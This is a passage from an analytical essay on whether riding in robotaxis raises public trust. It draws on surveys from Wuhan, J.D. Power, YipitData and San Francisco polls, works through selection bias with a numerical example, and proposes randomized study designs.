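A comparison within China is fairer. The Wuhan respondents' average score for trusting the technology's reliability works out at 3.8 out of 5. In Sun and colleagues' Chinese survey, which measured trust before any direct experience, non-professionals gave self-driving cars an average trust score of 4.0. They also worried little about privacy, at 2.4 out of 5. The two surveys used different questions, and Sun and colleagues asked about Level 3 cars, which keep a person at the wheel. Still, there is no sign that living with robotaxis had made people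 in Wuhan more trusting than other Chinese respondents.

Respondents' answers about data security correlated with their answers about safety, reliability and support for the government's promotion of robotaxis. Their answers about whether a robotaxi offers "good privacy" correlated instead with their views on speed, waiting times and fares. Respondents may have thought the privacy question was about riding without a driver listening, which is a feature of the service, and the data security question was about the company.

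All these answers, including the 66% figure for trust in the cars' reliability, date from at least a year before the breakdown of March 2026, when a hundred of the cars stopped at once.

### Why riders trust the cars more

J.D. Power (2024) found that confidence in riding in a self-driving vehicle was 76% among people who had ridden in a robotaxi, 34% among non-riders in cities with robotaxis, and 20% among the general public. Riders rated their experience 8.53 out of 10. The company surveyed 733 people in five cities and another 3,000 nationally, as Smart Cities Dive reported.

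The 42-point difference in confidence could arise entirely because people choose whether to ride, and those who are already confident are more likely to do so. For example, a city might have 1,000 residents, of whom 370 are confident and 630 are not. If 55 of the confident residents (about 15%) and 17 of the others (2.7%) take a ride, and nobody changes their mind afterwards, 76% of riders will be confident, compared with 34% of non-riders.

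| | Confident | Not confident | Share confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have ridden | 55 | 17 | 76% |
| Have not ridden | 315 | 613 | 34% |
| Everyone | 370 | 630 | 37% |

Riding had no effect in the imaginary city, yet its figures for riders and non-riders match J.D. Power's. The real effect of riding is probably greater than zero, but the comparison can't show how large it is.

Non-riders in robotaxi cities are also more confident in self-driving cars than the general public. J.D. Power attributes this gap to exposure, but companies launch where they expect customers, so residents of Phoenix and San Francisco might have been more confident than the rest of the country before the first car arrived.

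YipitData's receipts show that people who adopted Waymo were already heavier users of ride-hailing. In the first half of 2026, they made 13.9 more ride-hailing trips than Uber riders in the same cities who had never used Waymo (25.3 against 11.4). A year earlier, the difference was already 9.9 trips (22.8 against 12.9). Because about 70% of the gap already existed, looking only at 2026 would greatly overstate Waymo's effect.

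### Comparisons that allow for selection

One remedy is to follow the same people over time and compare them with a group that didn't ride. YipitData's figures allow this for the number of trips:

(25.3 − 22.8) − (11.4 − 12.9) = 2.5 + 1.5 = 4.0 extra trips

This is the effect of taking up Waymo if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, but they might not have. For example, someone who sells their car may start taking more rides of every kind and try Waymo for that reason. The figures also measure travel, not trust, though people who disliked the cars probably wouldn't keep paying for them.

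J.D. Power (2023) asked riders how their trust had changed. Forty-seven per cent said they gained trust during a ride, 51% kept the high level of trust they already had, and 2% lost trust, according to AutoInformed. These results suggest that riding reassures people, but they also confirm the selection problem, because half the riders trusted the cars from the start. The three groups add up to 100%, so nobody distrusted the car both before and after the ride, as some people in a sample of the general public surely would. Riders also recalled their earlier trust from memory, after a trip that had ended safely.

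Cai and Wang describe a South Korean field test in which passengers who had a better experience riding also had more trust, and those with more trust had a stronger intention to use robotaxis. This is good evidence that the quality of the ride matters, but passengers who already trust the car may also rate the same ride more highly.

Random invitations would solve most of the selection problem. A researcher could offer free rides to half of a random sample of residents and later survey everybody, including those who turned the offer down, because leaving them out would bring the problem back. The survey would show how being offered a ride affects the average resident's views, which matters more to a city than how riding affects enthusiasts' views.

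Waymo could test the effect of riding more cheaply by admitting people from a waiting list in random order, then comparing the attitudes of those let in with those of people still waiting. Both groups want to ride, so the difference between them would come from riding. The result would not apply to people who never joined the list.

In Austin and Atlanta, people get a Waymo by ordering an Uber, and can't be sure which kind of car will come. Waymo's co-chief executive called the experience a "crapshoot", according to Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). This annoys people who want a Waymo but is useful for research, because the offers are close to random and some go to passengers who weren't looking for one. Before the exclusive arrangement ends in January 2028, the companies could compare later bookings by people who were offered a Waymo with those by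 people who were offered a human driver for similar trips.

Because robotaxi services open in different cities at different times, researchers can poll a city before and after its service starts, then subtract any change in cities still waiting for one. Polls allow a rough version of this comparison for San Francisco. The local political group GrowSF found that 44% of the city's voters supported driverless taxis in September 2023 and 67% in July 2025. Nationally, support for local robotaxis was no higher in May 2026 (31%) than in late 2024 (32%).

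That suggests living with the cars raised support in San Francisco, despite the Cruise crash between the polls. But the national polls cover different dates, and national support grew somewhat between 2023 and late 2024. Each poll also reached different people. The service changed too, as Cruise left the city and Waymo opened to everyone, so voters may have been judging a better company by 2025.

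### When exposure hardens opposition

Seeing robotaxis every day doesn't seem to be enough to make most people trust them. Residents who don't use them face blocked streets without benefiting from the service. In J.D. Power's 2023 study, only 27% of non-riders in robotaxi cities were comfortable sharing the road with the cars. In Los Angeles, where anyone had been able to order a Waymo for more than a year, 9% of residents considered such cars safe from crashes.

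Exposure may also make people more critical of particular companies. In the Texas poll by the campaign group SAVE-US, Austin residents were more likely than people in Dallas or Houston to call the cars safe, but also more likely to want Tesla's robotaxis stopped. Tesla launched its service in Austin, so people there had the most time to judge it. Opinions of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, could explain the result equally well.

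Drivers who compete with robotaxis have a more direct reason to object. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. YipitData found that Uber trips fell almost as much among riders who had never used Waymo (13.2%) as among those who had (13.8%), so Waymo may not be the main cause. Drivers may still blame it because they see its cars on the street while their own income falls.

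Attacks on the cars attract more attention than polls. A crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown burned a Waymo in February 2024, and people protesting immigration raids in Los Angeles burned several in June 2025. The Los Angeles protests reduced Waymo's ridership for the rest of that summer. Neither attack is good evidence of what most residents thought. In San Francisco, support was much higher in the year after the fire than before it.

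The Wuhan breakdown was more serious because it directly affected passengers and other drivers and led to a long suspension. A poll of Wuhan residents repeating Cai and Wang's questions would show whether trust built over years of rides survives a failure on that scale. Bookings alone aren't enough to judge this while parts of the city remain closed to the service.

### Information and staff on board

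Companies would like to use safety statistics in place of rides, since statistics can reach far more people. There is little support for this in the experiments, where bad news seems to change minds more easily than reassurance. In Sun and colleagues' study, reading about a careful company barely raised non-professionals' trust, which was already high, while reading about a data leak lowered it. Reading about crashes also lowered trust in Othman's survey.

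Discussion may persuade people better than a short text. In the British government's workshops, many more people accepted the "careful and competent" standard afterwards than before, but people who accept a legal standard may still not want to ride. None of these studies showed people a robotaxi company's crash record and then checked whether they booked a ride. Waymo could test this by sending its record to a random half of the people who have installed its app but never used it, then comparing how many in each half book a ride.

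The evidence on onboard staff is just as limited. Mentioning a steward made no difference to Norwegians who read about a self-driving bus, but reading about a steward is a poor substitute for riding with one. London may soon offer a better test. Uber and Wayve's cars there started with a licensed driver at the wheel, and if the companies remove the drivers in some areas before others and keep fares the same, changes in bookings would show how much passengers valued having someone there.

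Remote staff already give driverless cars some help. Waymo's cars in California stopped for such help 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times for every 100 rides. Nearly half of Americans see the lack of human assistance as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, so some might be reassured that staff can step in, though others might be alarmed by how often it happens.
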